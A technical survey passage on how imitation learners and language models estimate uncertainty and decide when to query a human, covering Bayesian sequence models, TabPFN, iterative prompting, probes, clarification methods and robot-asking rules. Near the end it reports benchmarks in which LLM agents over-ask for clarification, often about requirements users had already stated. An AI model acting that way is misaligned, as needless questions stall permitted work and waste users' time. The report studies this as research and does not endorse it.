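These results support using language models to predict the next response, but they don't show that long simulations are valid. On the two-outcome sequences, the 7-billion-parameter model's probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by about 4 percentage points on average. After 256 tosses of a fair coin, the posterior standard deviation is only about 3 points. An error that hardly affects the log-loss can therefore be larger than the epistemic uncertainty a developer wants to measure. Averaging over many orderings brought the predictions considerably closer to the Bayesian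 ones, but doing this at every simulated step would multiply the computation.

Other evidence comes from experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, which compare small transformers with exact posterior predictions on tasks where the exact answer is known. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes these experiments and concludes that a trained sequence model can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks. This makes training on suitable sequences more promising than prompting a general language model.

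### Models trained for exchangeable data

Ye and Namkoong (2024) argue in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that pretraining an autoregressive model on many exchangeable sequences already amounts to Bayesian modelling. Pretraining corresponds to choosing a prior, and generating future observations corresponds to sampling from the posterior.

Mittal and colleagues show that designing a transformer to ignore the order of earlier observations does not guarantee exchangeability. In their counterexample, adapted here to a person's choices, a model gives A a probability of 2/3 for each of the first two choices. From the third choice on, the probability of B equals the share of earlier choices that were A. These predictions ignore the order of earlier choices, but they violate the martingale condition. If the first choice is A, the probability of B is 1/3 for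 the second choice and, on average, 5/6 for the third. In their experiments, the order-ignoring design did no better than a standard transformer on sequences of the trained length, and about 10% worse on longer ones. It also made simulation slower.

The best-known model in this family is TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. Its developers train it on a huge variety of artificial tables to predict the response in one row from the other rows, so that it approximates Bayesian prediction on a new table without retraining. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that TabPFN's uncertainty therefore depends on how the developers generated the artificial tables.

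TabPFN outputs a distribution for the next response, but no uncertainty about quantities such as the average response. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025), Nagler and Rügamer propose estimating that uncertainty with predictive resampling. Because TabPFN violates the martingale condition, they use it only for the starting prediction and then switch to a simpler updating rule that satisfies the condition exactly. Such rules have a smoothing setting that controls how far the simulated runs spread, so the developer has to choose a number that largely determines the epistemic uncertainty, as with the scale of an epinet's prior.

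Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, use TabPFN for every step instead. At each step they take the features of an existing row, sample a response from TabPFN's prediction and append the new row. At the end of each run they fit a simple regression and store its coefficients. They tested the method on 30 sources of data, 11 of them artificial, with 100 datasets from each. The table shows how often a region that should contain the true coefficients 95% of the time did so. The Bayesian bootstrap simulates new rows by repeating observed ones, and the copula method is a smoothed rule that satisfies the martingale condition.

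| Data | TabPFN | Bayesian bootstrap | Copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical responses, artificial | 99–100% | 46–66% | 97–100% |
| Numerical responses, real | 90–100% | 66–95% | 63–100% |
| Two categories, artificial | 78–91% | 78–91% | 100% |
| Two categories, real | 87–100% | 88–100% | 100% |
| More than two categories, real | 93–97% | 68–79% | Not applicable |

On real data, TabPFN was the most consistent of the three, even though it violates the martingale condition, which the copula rule satisfies. The copula rule's regions for categories were often far too large. Ng and colleagues infer that the condition is sufficient for useful results but not necessary. They also report better coverage than a Bayesian posterior, but the prior for that posterior was fitted to the same data, so the posterior counted the data twice.

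To detect failures, they check whether the coefficients stop changing as a run gets longer. Most stopped within 500 steps, and the slower ones within 1,000. This check catches runs that are too short, but it can miss a steady bias. For example, the model that drifted from 50% to 82% would eventually level off near 100% and pass the check.

Ng and colleagues consider ordinary language models less suitable, because their predictions depend on the order of the examples and they aren't trained to make Bayesian predictions. An imitator could use TabPFN directly if each of the person's decisions fits in a row of a table, but not if the person writes free text. The imitator would also need uncertainty estimates for its response to a single input, whereas these experiments tested coefficients that summarise a whole dataset. Each run took between 70 and 200 seconds, which would make it hard to ask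 for help in real time, although runs can be done in parallel.

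## Prompting and probing tests for language models

A language model's errors accumulate over long simulations, so some tests add only one answer to the prompt and repeat the question. If the model has already learned how people answer, the added answer should not change its prediction. Otherwise, the answer should provide new information. Johnson and colleagues' training on pairs of human answers relies on the same logic, but a developer can run these tests on a model without that training.

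### Iterative prompting

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024. The developer samples an answer y₁ to a question x, appends it to the prompt, asks again and records the second answer, y₂. The chain rule of probability combines the two predictions into a joint prediction:

P(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁)

Longer chains add each new answer to the prompt in the same way. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts the method to computer programs, calls the result a pseudo joint distribution. After grouping equivalent answers, the developer measures how far this joint prediction is from one that treats the answers as independent:

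mutual information = KL(P(y₁, y₂) || P(y₁) × P(y₂))

This is the mutual information between two answers from one model. In an ensemble, it is between an answer and the choice of network.

The method assumes that the true answers are independent, as they would be if two strangers each answered the same question, so any dependence in the model's joint prediction counts as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a question asks for one component of the fire triangle, and people name heat, fuel and oxygen equally often. The table gives the probabilities of heat, fuel and oxygen, in that order, for five possible models. Seeing "fuel" or "oxygen" has the corresponding effect.

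| Model | First answer | After seeing "heat" | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all three answers | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| Thinks only one is right, but not which | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.099 |
| Knows all three, but tends to copy | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.460 |
| Knows all three, but avoids repetition | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Always says "heat" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

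The method gives the right result for the first two models, but it gives high scores to the copying model and the model that avoids repetition, even though their first answers have exactly the right probabilities. Johnson and colleagues' variance formula would at least identify the model that avoids repetition, because it gives a negative value (−0.11) for that model, whereas mutual information is positive whichever way the prediction moves.

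*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* treats a mutual information score of zero as a sign that a program is probably correct. But mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the first answer, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero whether or not the answer is right.

### Ignorance or suggestibility

If the true answers are independent, a high score does reveal an error. The KL divergence between the predicted and true pairs of answers has three parts, none of which can be negative:

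KL(predicted pair || true pair) = mutual information + KL for the first answer + KL for the second answer

The last two parts compare the prediction for each answer on its own with the true distribution. The prediction comes first in these divergences, the reverse of the order for log-loss. For the copying model, both parts are zero, so its whole error of 0.460 nats comes from how the answer in the prompt changes its prediction. That error would never affect an imitator that answers without a sample answer in its prompt. For the model that always outputs "heat", the mutual information is zero and the other two parts are 1.099 nats each.

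Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that changed its answer because it lacked knowledge from one that was swayed by an answer in the prompt. It is also doubtful that answers to a repeated question should be independent for a model trained on ordinary text. When a question appears twice in one document, the second answer usually matches the first because the author is repeating it, so a model that imitated such documents perfectly would also repeat the first answer. But in a list of examples, authors avoid repeating themselves.

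A developer could measure suggestibility with questions whose answers are known to be random. If the prompt reports that a fair coin landed heads and asks for the next toss, any change in the prediction is due to suggestibility, because the first toss doesn't affect the second. But a model may copy the prompt more readily on some topics, so a correction based on coins might not work for a question about medicine.

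### A poor result in 2026

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* tested six uncertainty scores. The one labeled "mutual information" is the iterative-prompting score, so the results are not evidence about the mutual information of an ensemble. The test ranked answers by uncertainty and measured how well rejecting the most uncertain ones removed errors, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance.

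For Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, the iterative-prompting score achieved 0.014, compared with 0.421 for semantic entropy. This matches the weak results Tomov and colleagues found for iterative prompting on questions with several right answers. Ambiguity can't fully explain this, though, because the score was also close to zero on AmbigQA's unambiguous questions.

On TriviaQA, the result depended heavily on the model. The score reached 0.204 for Qwen3 14B, about 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.77 for a version of Qwen3 14B tuned to give more varied answers. One possible explanation is that the ordinary Qwen model repeats itself too often for a second answer to add much information. Its answers must still vary somewhat, since semantic entropy reached 0.641 with the same model and questions. Sampling noise may also contribute, because the researchers drew only ten samples per question and a joint distribution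 is harder to estimate than a marginal one.

### A larger model in place of the truth

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), a different study from the one on snapshots, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues looked for epistemic uncertainty in ordinary text. In their example, the text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, "Sweden", so uncertainty about the next word is epistemic, whereas "Vänern is" could continue in many ways.

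"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" (Ahdritz et al., 2024) uses a larger model as a substitute for the true next-token distribution, which is unknown. It runs a small and a large model on the same text and selects tokens for which the small model's prediction has an entropy of 2 to 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). It labels the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy is close to zero, labels it aleatoric if the large model is about as uncertain as the small one, and leaves out the cases in between. It also balances the two classes, including by preceding token, because any model is often uncertain after a full stop.

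They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the small model's internal activations. Once trained, the probes had no access to the large model. Activations from the middle layers worked best. The training text came from Wikipedia articles too recent for the models to have seen, and they used the other three kinds of text to test whether the probes worked beyond Wikipedia without further training. The table gives the probability that a probe correctly ranks a random pair of tokens, one from each class (0.5 is chance).

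| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Program code | European Parliament | Question-and-answer forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

On Wikipedia, the probes classified 85% to 86% of tokens correctly for the LLaMA models and 79% for Pythia. On the other texts, the figures were 70% to 80% for LLaMA and 62% to 71% for Pythia. Ranking tokens by the small model's entropy alone scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on Wikipedia. The transfer to other texts suggests that the probes learned more than which words tend to precede facts in an encyclopedia. But Ahdritz and colleagues found that the first layer of Pythia 1.4B already contained enough information to separate the classes, so simple cues in the text may explain part of the result.

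A deployed imitator would have a harder task. Restoring the in-between cases lowered the score for LLaMA 7B and 65B to about 0.83 and the accuracy to about 75%. Performance dropped much further without balanced classes, since the large model is rarely confident where the small one is this uncertain. A small neural network trained to predict the large model's entropy found only 14% of the tokens where that entropy was below 1 bit, and 70% of its flags were correct. Another version found 27%, but about half of its flags were wrong. An imitator that requested help only when such a probe flagged a token would miss most of its epistemic uncertainty.

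The labels also apply to individual tokens, whereas an imitator needs to know whether to trust a whole response. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model produces a new distribution at every token. Uncertainty about a response therefore builds up over a sequence of predictions. Sometimes one token determines the answer, such as the first token of a country's name, but people can also express the same choice in many ways.

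Tomov and colleagues' probes did much worse on questions with several right answers. The probes had to predict the size of a model's error on any question, including those where the model knows only some of the answers. Ahdritz and colleagues' task was easier because it compared two extremes.

### When the larger model is ignorant too

If neither model has learned a fact, both are uncertain about it, and that uncertainty is labeled aleatoric. One of Ahdritz and colleagues' examples breaks off partway through the dates in a biography. The rest of the date is a fact, so more knowledge could remove the uncertainty, but the token is labeled aleatoric because the large model's entropy is high.

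Labelling errors affect both the evaluation and the training of a probe. Suppose 20% of the tokens labelled aleatoric are facts that neither model has learned. A perfect detector of epistemic uncertainty would classify them as epistemic, so with classes of equal size it would score only 90% accuracy. A probe trained on the same labels would learn to classify such facts as unpredictable, although a human might know the answer.

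Errors also occur in the other direction. If the large model has memorised a passage, it will predict each word confidently, even where an author could easily have written something else. The small model's uncertainty at those words will then be wrongly labelled epistemic. Using recent articles reduces this risk, but they can quote old texts.

A larger model should have learned more facts, which would remove some of the wrong labels, although it may also have memorised more. Replacing the 30B model with the 65B one made little difference. Probes trained on the 30B model's labels scored 0.87 against the 65B model's labels, compared with 0.88 for similar probes trained on the 65B labels. The labels are therefore stable within the LLaMA family, but they could still be wrong, because the two models shared their training data and probably lack many of the same facts.

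A larger general-purpose model is a poor substitute for the truth when the smaller model is meant to imitate one particular person. Suppose the person always picks A, but neither model has seen any of their choices. Both models predict 50/50, so the uncertainty is labeled aleatoric, even though asking the person once would remove it. The probe predicts whether a larger model would be more confident, so it could help a developer decide when to pass a question to the larger model, but not when to ask the person.

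### Copying as a sign of ignorance

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs a larger model only to check the results. In their in-context learning test, the small model receives a completed sentence as a hint, then a marker indicating a new document, then the original, incomplete sentence.

Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate this with a model that initially gives Sweden and Norway a probability of 0.4 each as the location of Vänern, and Europe 0.2. The hint "Sweden" might raise Sweden's probability to 0.9, while the hint "Norway" might raise Norway's to 0.9 instead. The test takes the lowest entropy after any hint, here 0.39 nats, down from 1.05 without a hint. A large fall suggests epistemic uncertainty. For the prompt "Sweden has beautiful", the hint "landscapes" should have less effect because "lakes" remains just as plausible.

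In a preliminary experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial yes-or-no questions. A digit in each question showed whether its answer was fixed or chosen at random each time. The model learned to repeat the answer given in a hint when the question had a fixed answer, even if the hint was wrong, and to ignore the hint when the answer was random. So a network can learn to use an example only when it is informative, at least when the data clearly mark which questions have fixed answers.

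On Wikipedia text, the test did worse than the probes. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, it scored 0.68 to 0.71, versus 0.52 to 0.56 for ordinary entropy. With LLaMA 30B as the small model and 65B as the large one, it scored 0.61. The test often failed where the large model seemed to lack knowledge, so some apparent mistakes may have been correct detections. In the unfinished date example, the small model's copying counted against the test, although copying is reasonable when the date is unknown.

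The test can fail when a model is too suggestible. Pythia models tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt, and the test scored 0.53 to 0.54 on Wikipedia, no better than entropy. Removing the marker between documents lowered the score for LLaMA from 0.68 to 0.56, perhaps because the model then treats the two sentences as parts of one document, where repetition is normal. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that the markers used in pretraining affect how readily a model copies.

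All these models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Larger models may be better at recognising when a hint is informative, but training them to follow instructions could make them defer more to what the user has written. A developer would have to repeat the test for each new model.

### Rewriting an unclear question

Another prompting method varies the question. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarified versions of a question, sample answers to each, and pool the answers. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version might specify the United States and another France. The uncertainty of the pooled answers then splits in two:

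entropy of all answers = mutual information between answer and version + average entropy within a version

Hou and colleagues call the variation between versions of the question aleatoric, because it comes from ambiguity about what the user means. They call the variation within versions epistemic, because it remains after the question is clear. For an ensemble of networks, the formula is the same but the names are reversed, because the networks differ in what they have learned.

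Suppose a question about a country's president has two equally weighted versions, each specifying a different country. If the model confidently names a different president for each, the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, all of it aleatoric. If it instead splits its probability evenly between the same two names for both countries, the total is still 0.693 nats, but all of it is epistemic.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the epistemic label is correct only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. The question about the fire triangle is already clear, so its versions would all mean the same thing. If a model named the three components equally often, its answers to each version would have 1.099 nats of entropy. The method would classify all of it as epistemic, even if people answered in the same proportions. Hou and colleagues therefore concentrate on the aleatoric part.

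They tested that part by using it to separate ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. The questions came from AmbigQA, which contains real search queries, and AmbigInst, a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions they created. GPT-3.5 answered both sets. The table gives the scores, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9 | 66.0 |
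| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 71.7 | 81.3 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 89.8 | 96.7 |

Most of the remaining difficulty seems to be in writing the clarifications. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only after one reads Wikipedia, so a model that doesn't know about them will underestimate the aleatoric uncertainty.

As with the Harry Potter question, the user could remove the "aleatoric" variation by choosing one of the versions, and Hou and colleagues suggest offering that choice when this variation is high. An imitator that asked only about "epistemic" uncertainty would not ask the user which version they meant, which is the most helpful question. Reducing variation within versions requires a different source of information, such as a reference work or the demonstrator's past answers.

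### Measuring differences in meaning by degree

Hou and colleagues sort answers into groups with the same meaning, so two answers count as either identical or completely different. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. Its method, Spectral Uncertainty, distinguishes a model whose answers vary between "extremely high" and "somewhat high" temperatures from one whose answers have nothing in common.

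The method converts each answer into a vector and builds a table of the similarities between every pair of answers, with 1 for identical meanings. It divides the table by the number of answers, finds its eigenvalues λ, and calculates their entropy:

von Neumann entropy = −Σ λ ln λ

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 if the answers mean the same thing (s = 1) and 0.693 nats if they have nothing in common (s = 0). At s = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.325 nats, whereas sorting the answers into groups can only give 0 or 0.693.

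Walha and colleagues use the same clarified versions as Hou and colleagues and assign the parts the same way. The total is the von Neumann entropy of all the answers together, the epistemic part is the average entropy within each version, and the aleatoric part is the difference. They prove that a split of this form is valid for any concave measure of uncertainty and any variable held fixed. The proof only adds and subtracts the average entropy, so it guarantees that the parts sum to the total but doesn't show that they measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. That depends on what varies between the versions.

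Walha and colleagues report that their method detects ambiguous questions and predicts which answers are correct better than earlier methods. These tests support the estimates of aleatoric and total uncertainty, but neither tests the epistemic estimate on its own. A finer measure of similarity also can't solve the fire-triangle problem, because heat, fuel and oxygen are different answers.

### Classifying questions as ambiguous

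*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* trains classifiers to recognise ambiguous questions directly. On AmbigQA, with human labels, the classifiers for five models scored between 0.69 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, with labels from a language model, they scored about 0.62. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, internal activations alone scored 0.71 to 0.73, while no single uncertainty score exceeded 0.55. The activations thus contain information about ambiguity that isn't apparent from the variation in the model's answers.

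The researchers used this classifier to better predict wrong answers. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, then weighted the two by the estimated probability that a question was ambiguous. For Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, this raised the result for semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513, on the scale where 1 is ideal. The gain was much smaller when all six uncertainty scores were combined, from 0.555 to 0.571.

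In one example, a user asks how many levels Pac-Man has. The answer may be 256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops increasing. An error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error, and another way of using the ambiguity classifier's output reduced this to almost zero. Yet the classifier gave the question only a 53% probability of being ambiguous, compared with 44% for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

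The gains may not all come from recognising ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the classifier raised the iterative-prompting result for Qwen3 14B from 0.204 to 0.568, but with the dataset's own ambiguity labels the result was 0.196. The researchers suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier's output may reflect a question's difficulty as well as its ambiguity, which would help to predict errors even on clear questions.

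## Rules for when to query the human

An imitator with a good estimate of its uncertainty still has to decide when to query the human. The simplest rule is to ask whenever the entropy of its prediction exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5 nats. Suppose a person picks between A and B at random, and the imitator has already learned this. Its prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so it asks. The person answers "A", but the prediction stays the same, so the imitator asks again every time it encounters the same situation. A threshold above 0.693 would stop these queries, but no prediction over two options has a higher entropy, so the imitator would never ask about any choice between two options.

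KnowNo, a method for robots described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. The robot scores the possible actions, keeps those above a cut-off, and asks for help if more than one remains. Its developers choose the cut-off so that the kept actions include the right one with a set probability, such as 95%. If a person picks at random between two actions, both will usually remain and the robot will ask for help, however well it knows the odds.

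### Asking with the leftover probability

Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models of the demonstrator. At each step, their imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
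3. It takes an action with the resulting probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

The table applies the rule to three pairs of models. The last column gives the mutual information if both models have equal weight.

| Predictions for (A, B) | Lowest for A | Lowest for B | Chance of asking | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
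| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.021 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

In the first row, the models agree that the demonstrator chooses at random, so the imitator never asks. The imitator ignores the weights of the models it has kept, so an unlikely model can prompt as many questions as a likely one. In return, as long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the demonstrator is to take it.

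With α set to 0.01, the imitator that starts with equal weights on "always A", "always B" and "picks at random" is certain to ask at first. If the person answers "A", the chance of asking on the next visit falls to 0.5. If the person always picks A, the imitator discards the random model after seven answers and stops asking. If the person picks at random, the imitator rules out the other two models once it has seen both answers, which takes about three questions on average.

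A random chooser also gives seven identical answers in a row one time in 64. The imitator then discards the true model and repeats the same option forever. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of ever discarding the true model is at most α divided by the model's prior weight, a bound of 3% here. A smaller α lowers this risk, but the imitator then keeps wrong models longer and asks more questions.

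The rule was tested in a simulation of the travel agent, who chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three clients. For each client, each feature has a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, each with about 12,000 client requests, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions. Clients would leave if their recommendations clearly came from the wrong distribution, but none left. At step 1,000 of one run, the probability of one recommendation ranged from 11% to 44% across the kept models. The true probability was 22%, and the imitator used 11%.

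The simulation included the true model among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. A developer also has to estimate the true model's prior weight to choose α, and they have no general method for this.

### What a trained network has to supply

A neural version of the rule needs several complete sets of probabilities for the same input. These could come from ensemble members, samples from an approximate posterior, or an epinet run with different values of z.

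The rule is sensitive to small errors in these probabilities. Suppose ten ensemble members have nearly learned that a person chooses at random, and their predictions for A range from 0.46 to 0.54. The lowest prediction for each option is 0.46, so the imitator asks the remaining 8% of the time. Adding members can lower these minimums but never raise them. An exact posterior would eventually discard the less accurate models, but an ordinary ensemble weights all members equally.

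Free text makes this worse. If a reply could take 1,000 equally likely forms, and for each form at least one member gives half the correct probability, the imitator queries the human half the time. Grouping replies by meaning before taking the minimum would reduce the problem.

The rule also fails if all the members make the same wrong prediction, because it then leaves no probability for asking the human. This can happen when a posterior narrows on the wrong model. A network trained on pairs of human answers could instead query the human when its estimated variance is high, much as low confidence ruled out risky crossings of the frozen lake.

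### Robots that ask

Most experiments with imitation learners that query a human come from robotics and build on DAgger. The robot acts, an expert supplies the right actions for the situations it gets into, and the robot retrains on the enlarged dataset. In *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), the human decides when to take over, so they must watch constantly. In other variants, the robot decides when to ask for help. *DISEIL* (2026) compares five of these, which differ only in the signal that triggers a request. The last column of the table gives the expected behaviour for each signal at a familiar fork where the demonstrators take both routes.

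| Method | Signal for asking | At a familiar fork |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | A classifier predicts that the robot will deviate from the expert | Likely to ask |
| DropoutDAgger | Actions vary between dropout runs | Likely to ask if the runs choose different routes |
| EnsembleDAgger | Ensemble members' actions vary, or differ from the expert's | Likely to ask |
| ThriftyDAgger | Ensemble members' actions vary, or failure seems likely | Likely to ask |
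| Diff-DAgger | The robot's planned action has a high training loss | Unlikely to ask |

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) assumes that the expert mostly has one way of acting. The expert in its pendulum experiment had no noise. The expert for a simulated running robot did vary, but each network predicted a single action, so it could not represent this variation. For the same loss of performance during training, limiting the variance among the networks trained a better robot than limiting the distance between the robot's action and the expert's. Distance is a poor guide because an untrained robot sometimes agrees with the expert by chance.

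Menda and colleagues did not design EnsembleDAgger to minimise questions within an episode. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out that the method requires the expert to keep acting throughout training.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) let the user set a budget in *ThriftyDAgger*. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks in situations that are among the top 1% for ensemble variance or for estimated risk of failure. The risk estimate catches familiar situations that need precision, such as moving a spoon close to someone's mouth. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the human as

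burden = number of interruptions × (switching time + length of each intervention)

If switching takes 20 time steps, one intervention of 40 steps takes 60 in total, while four of 10 steps take 120. The robot therefore uses a stricter risk threshold for taking back control than for giving it up. When it could still ask for help after training, it completed every trial of a simulated and a physical task. In a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing another task, the robots' performance was 80% higher than with the next best method, with fewer interruptions. But a budget controls only the number of questions. If demonstrators take different routes at a fork, the robot could use up its budget asking about the fork because the variance there is high.

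Lee and colleagues designed Diff-DAgger for such forks. Their robot uses a diffusion policy, which learns to turn random noise into a sequence of actions. Before acting, the robot calculates the training loss for its own plan and checks whether the loss stays above a high percentile of the training data's losses for several steps. Both routes around an obstacle have a low loss if both occur in the data. In their pushing task, two experts took turns, one trained to rotate the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

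On simulated tasks with camera images, where the robots failed about half the time without help, Diff-DAgger's requests for help predicted failure with an F1 score 42.7% higher than EnsembleDAgger's and 22.6% higher than ThriftyDAgger's. The F1 score penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. These figures are averages over all three tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of varied demonstrations. A low loss shows only that a plan resembles the data. If the robot has trained on only one demonstration at a fork, the loss may be low for that route, but it does not show how often the expert takes the other.

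### Language-model agents that ask

Language-model agents usually decide for themselves when to ask, and they often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other agent exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the agents asked in total, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, and 53% concerned one the user had already stated.

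Asking could also do harm. About 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with such an answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for other runs. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four users named 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent succeeded on the original request when it didn't ask.

Models also differ in whether they tend to ask too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) had a language model grade the questions agents asked about incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task and GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.0. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 49% of the real obstacles (recall), and 40%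 of its questions addressed one (precision). It solved 24% of the tasks within three attempts.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models place pieces according to ambiguous instructions. All three models tested asked more often when the entropy of their beliefs was higher. Asking more often is reasonable when the user has one particular piece in mind. In all four benchmarks, there was a definite fact the agents didn't know, so the results don't show how they would respond to a person who chooses at random.

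### What the two errors cost

If a task has one right answer, the costs of mistakes and questions determine the threshold. Suppose a mistake costs M and a question costs Q. The imitator's best guess is right with probability p, and the person's answer is right with probability r. Guessing costs (1 − p)M on average and asking costs Q + (1 − r)M, so the imitator should ask when

p < r − Q/M

If the penalty for a mistake is ten times the penalty for asking a question, the imitator should ask an infallible person whenever p is below 90%, and a person who is right 80% of the time whenever p is below 70%. The rule for an infallible person is Chow's rule, a standard result about when a classifier should abstain. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tests vision-language models with a simulated human who is right 80% of the time. One version prompts the model to ask exactly when its estimated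 chance of being right is below a threshold calculated from the penalties.

Applied to a person who chooses at random, the formula brings back the thousand questions, because p is never above 0.5. But an imitator that draws A or B at random reproduces this person's behaviour perfectly, so it makes no mistake by not asking. Its threshold should depend on g, the probability that the person has a fixed choice it has not learned. If the same situation comes up n times, guessing is wrong half the time and costs nM/2. If one answer would settle the matter, the imitator should ask when

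g > 2Q / (nM)

Suppose a question takes the person one minute and a mistake takes 20 minutes to undo. The imitator should ask when g is above 10% if the situation comes up once, and above 0.2% if it comes up 50 times. Over 1,000 visits, an imitator that mistakes ignorance for randomness makes about 500 wrong guesses, which take 10,000 minutes to undo. If it instead mistakes randomness for ignorance, it wastes at most 1,000 minutes on questions. Constant questions would waste more time than wrong guesses if mistakes took less than two minutes to undo.

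Timing also matters. Lin and colleagues point out that two situations can have the same risk of failure even though a quick question would prevent failure in only one of them, because in the other the system may already have done something irreversible. For example, if a robot asks which glass to use after pouring the drink, the answer comes too late to help, even if the robot estimated its uncertainty well.

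### Asking the same question twice

An imitator that mistakes randomness for ignorance collects evidence that could correct the mistake. Suppose it predicts 50/50 for each of 100 people and attributes all of its uncertainty to not knowing their fixed choices. If it is right, two answers from the same person will always match. If only 75 of the 100 pairs match, about half of the people were choosing at random, because two answers from someone who chooses at random match half the time. The imitator should then lower g from 1 to about 0.5 for similar people. Each person's second answer must be independent of the first.

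Repeated questions also become less useful. If the imitator starts with a uniform prior over the probability of A, its epistemic uncertainty about the next choice falls on average from 0.193 nats to 0.039 after ten answers and about 0.005 after a hundred. Eventually, another answer is worth less than the person's time.

An imitator that mistakes its own ignorance for randomness in people's choices collects no such evidence, because it doesn't ask. Its developer can detect this mistake by having it occasionally ask when its rule doesn't call for a query. For example, it could put the same question twice to ten people whom it believes to be choosing evenly at random between two answers. If it is right, all ten pairs of answers will match only about once in 1,000 trials, so ten matches from these 20 questions would be strong evidence of ignorance.
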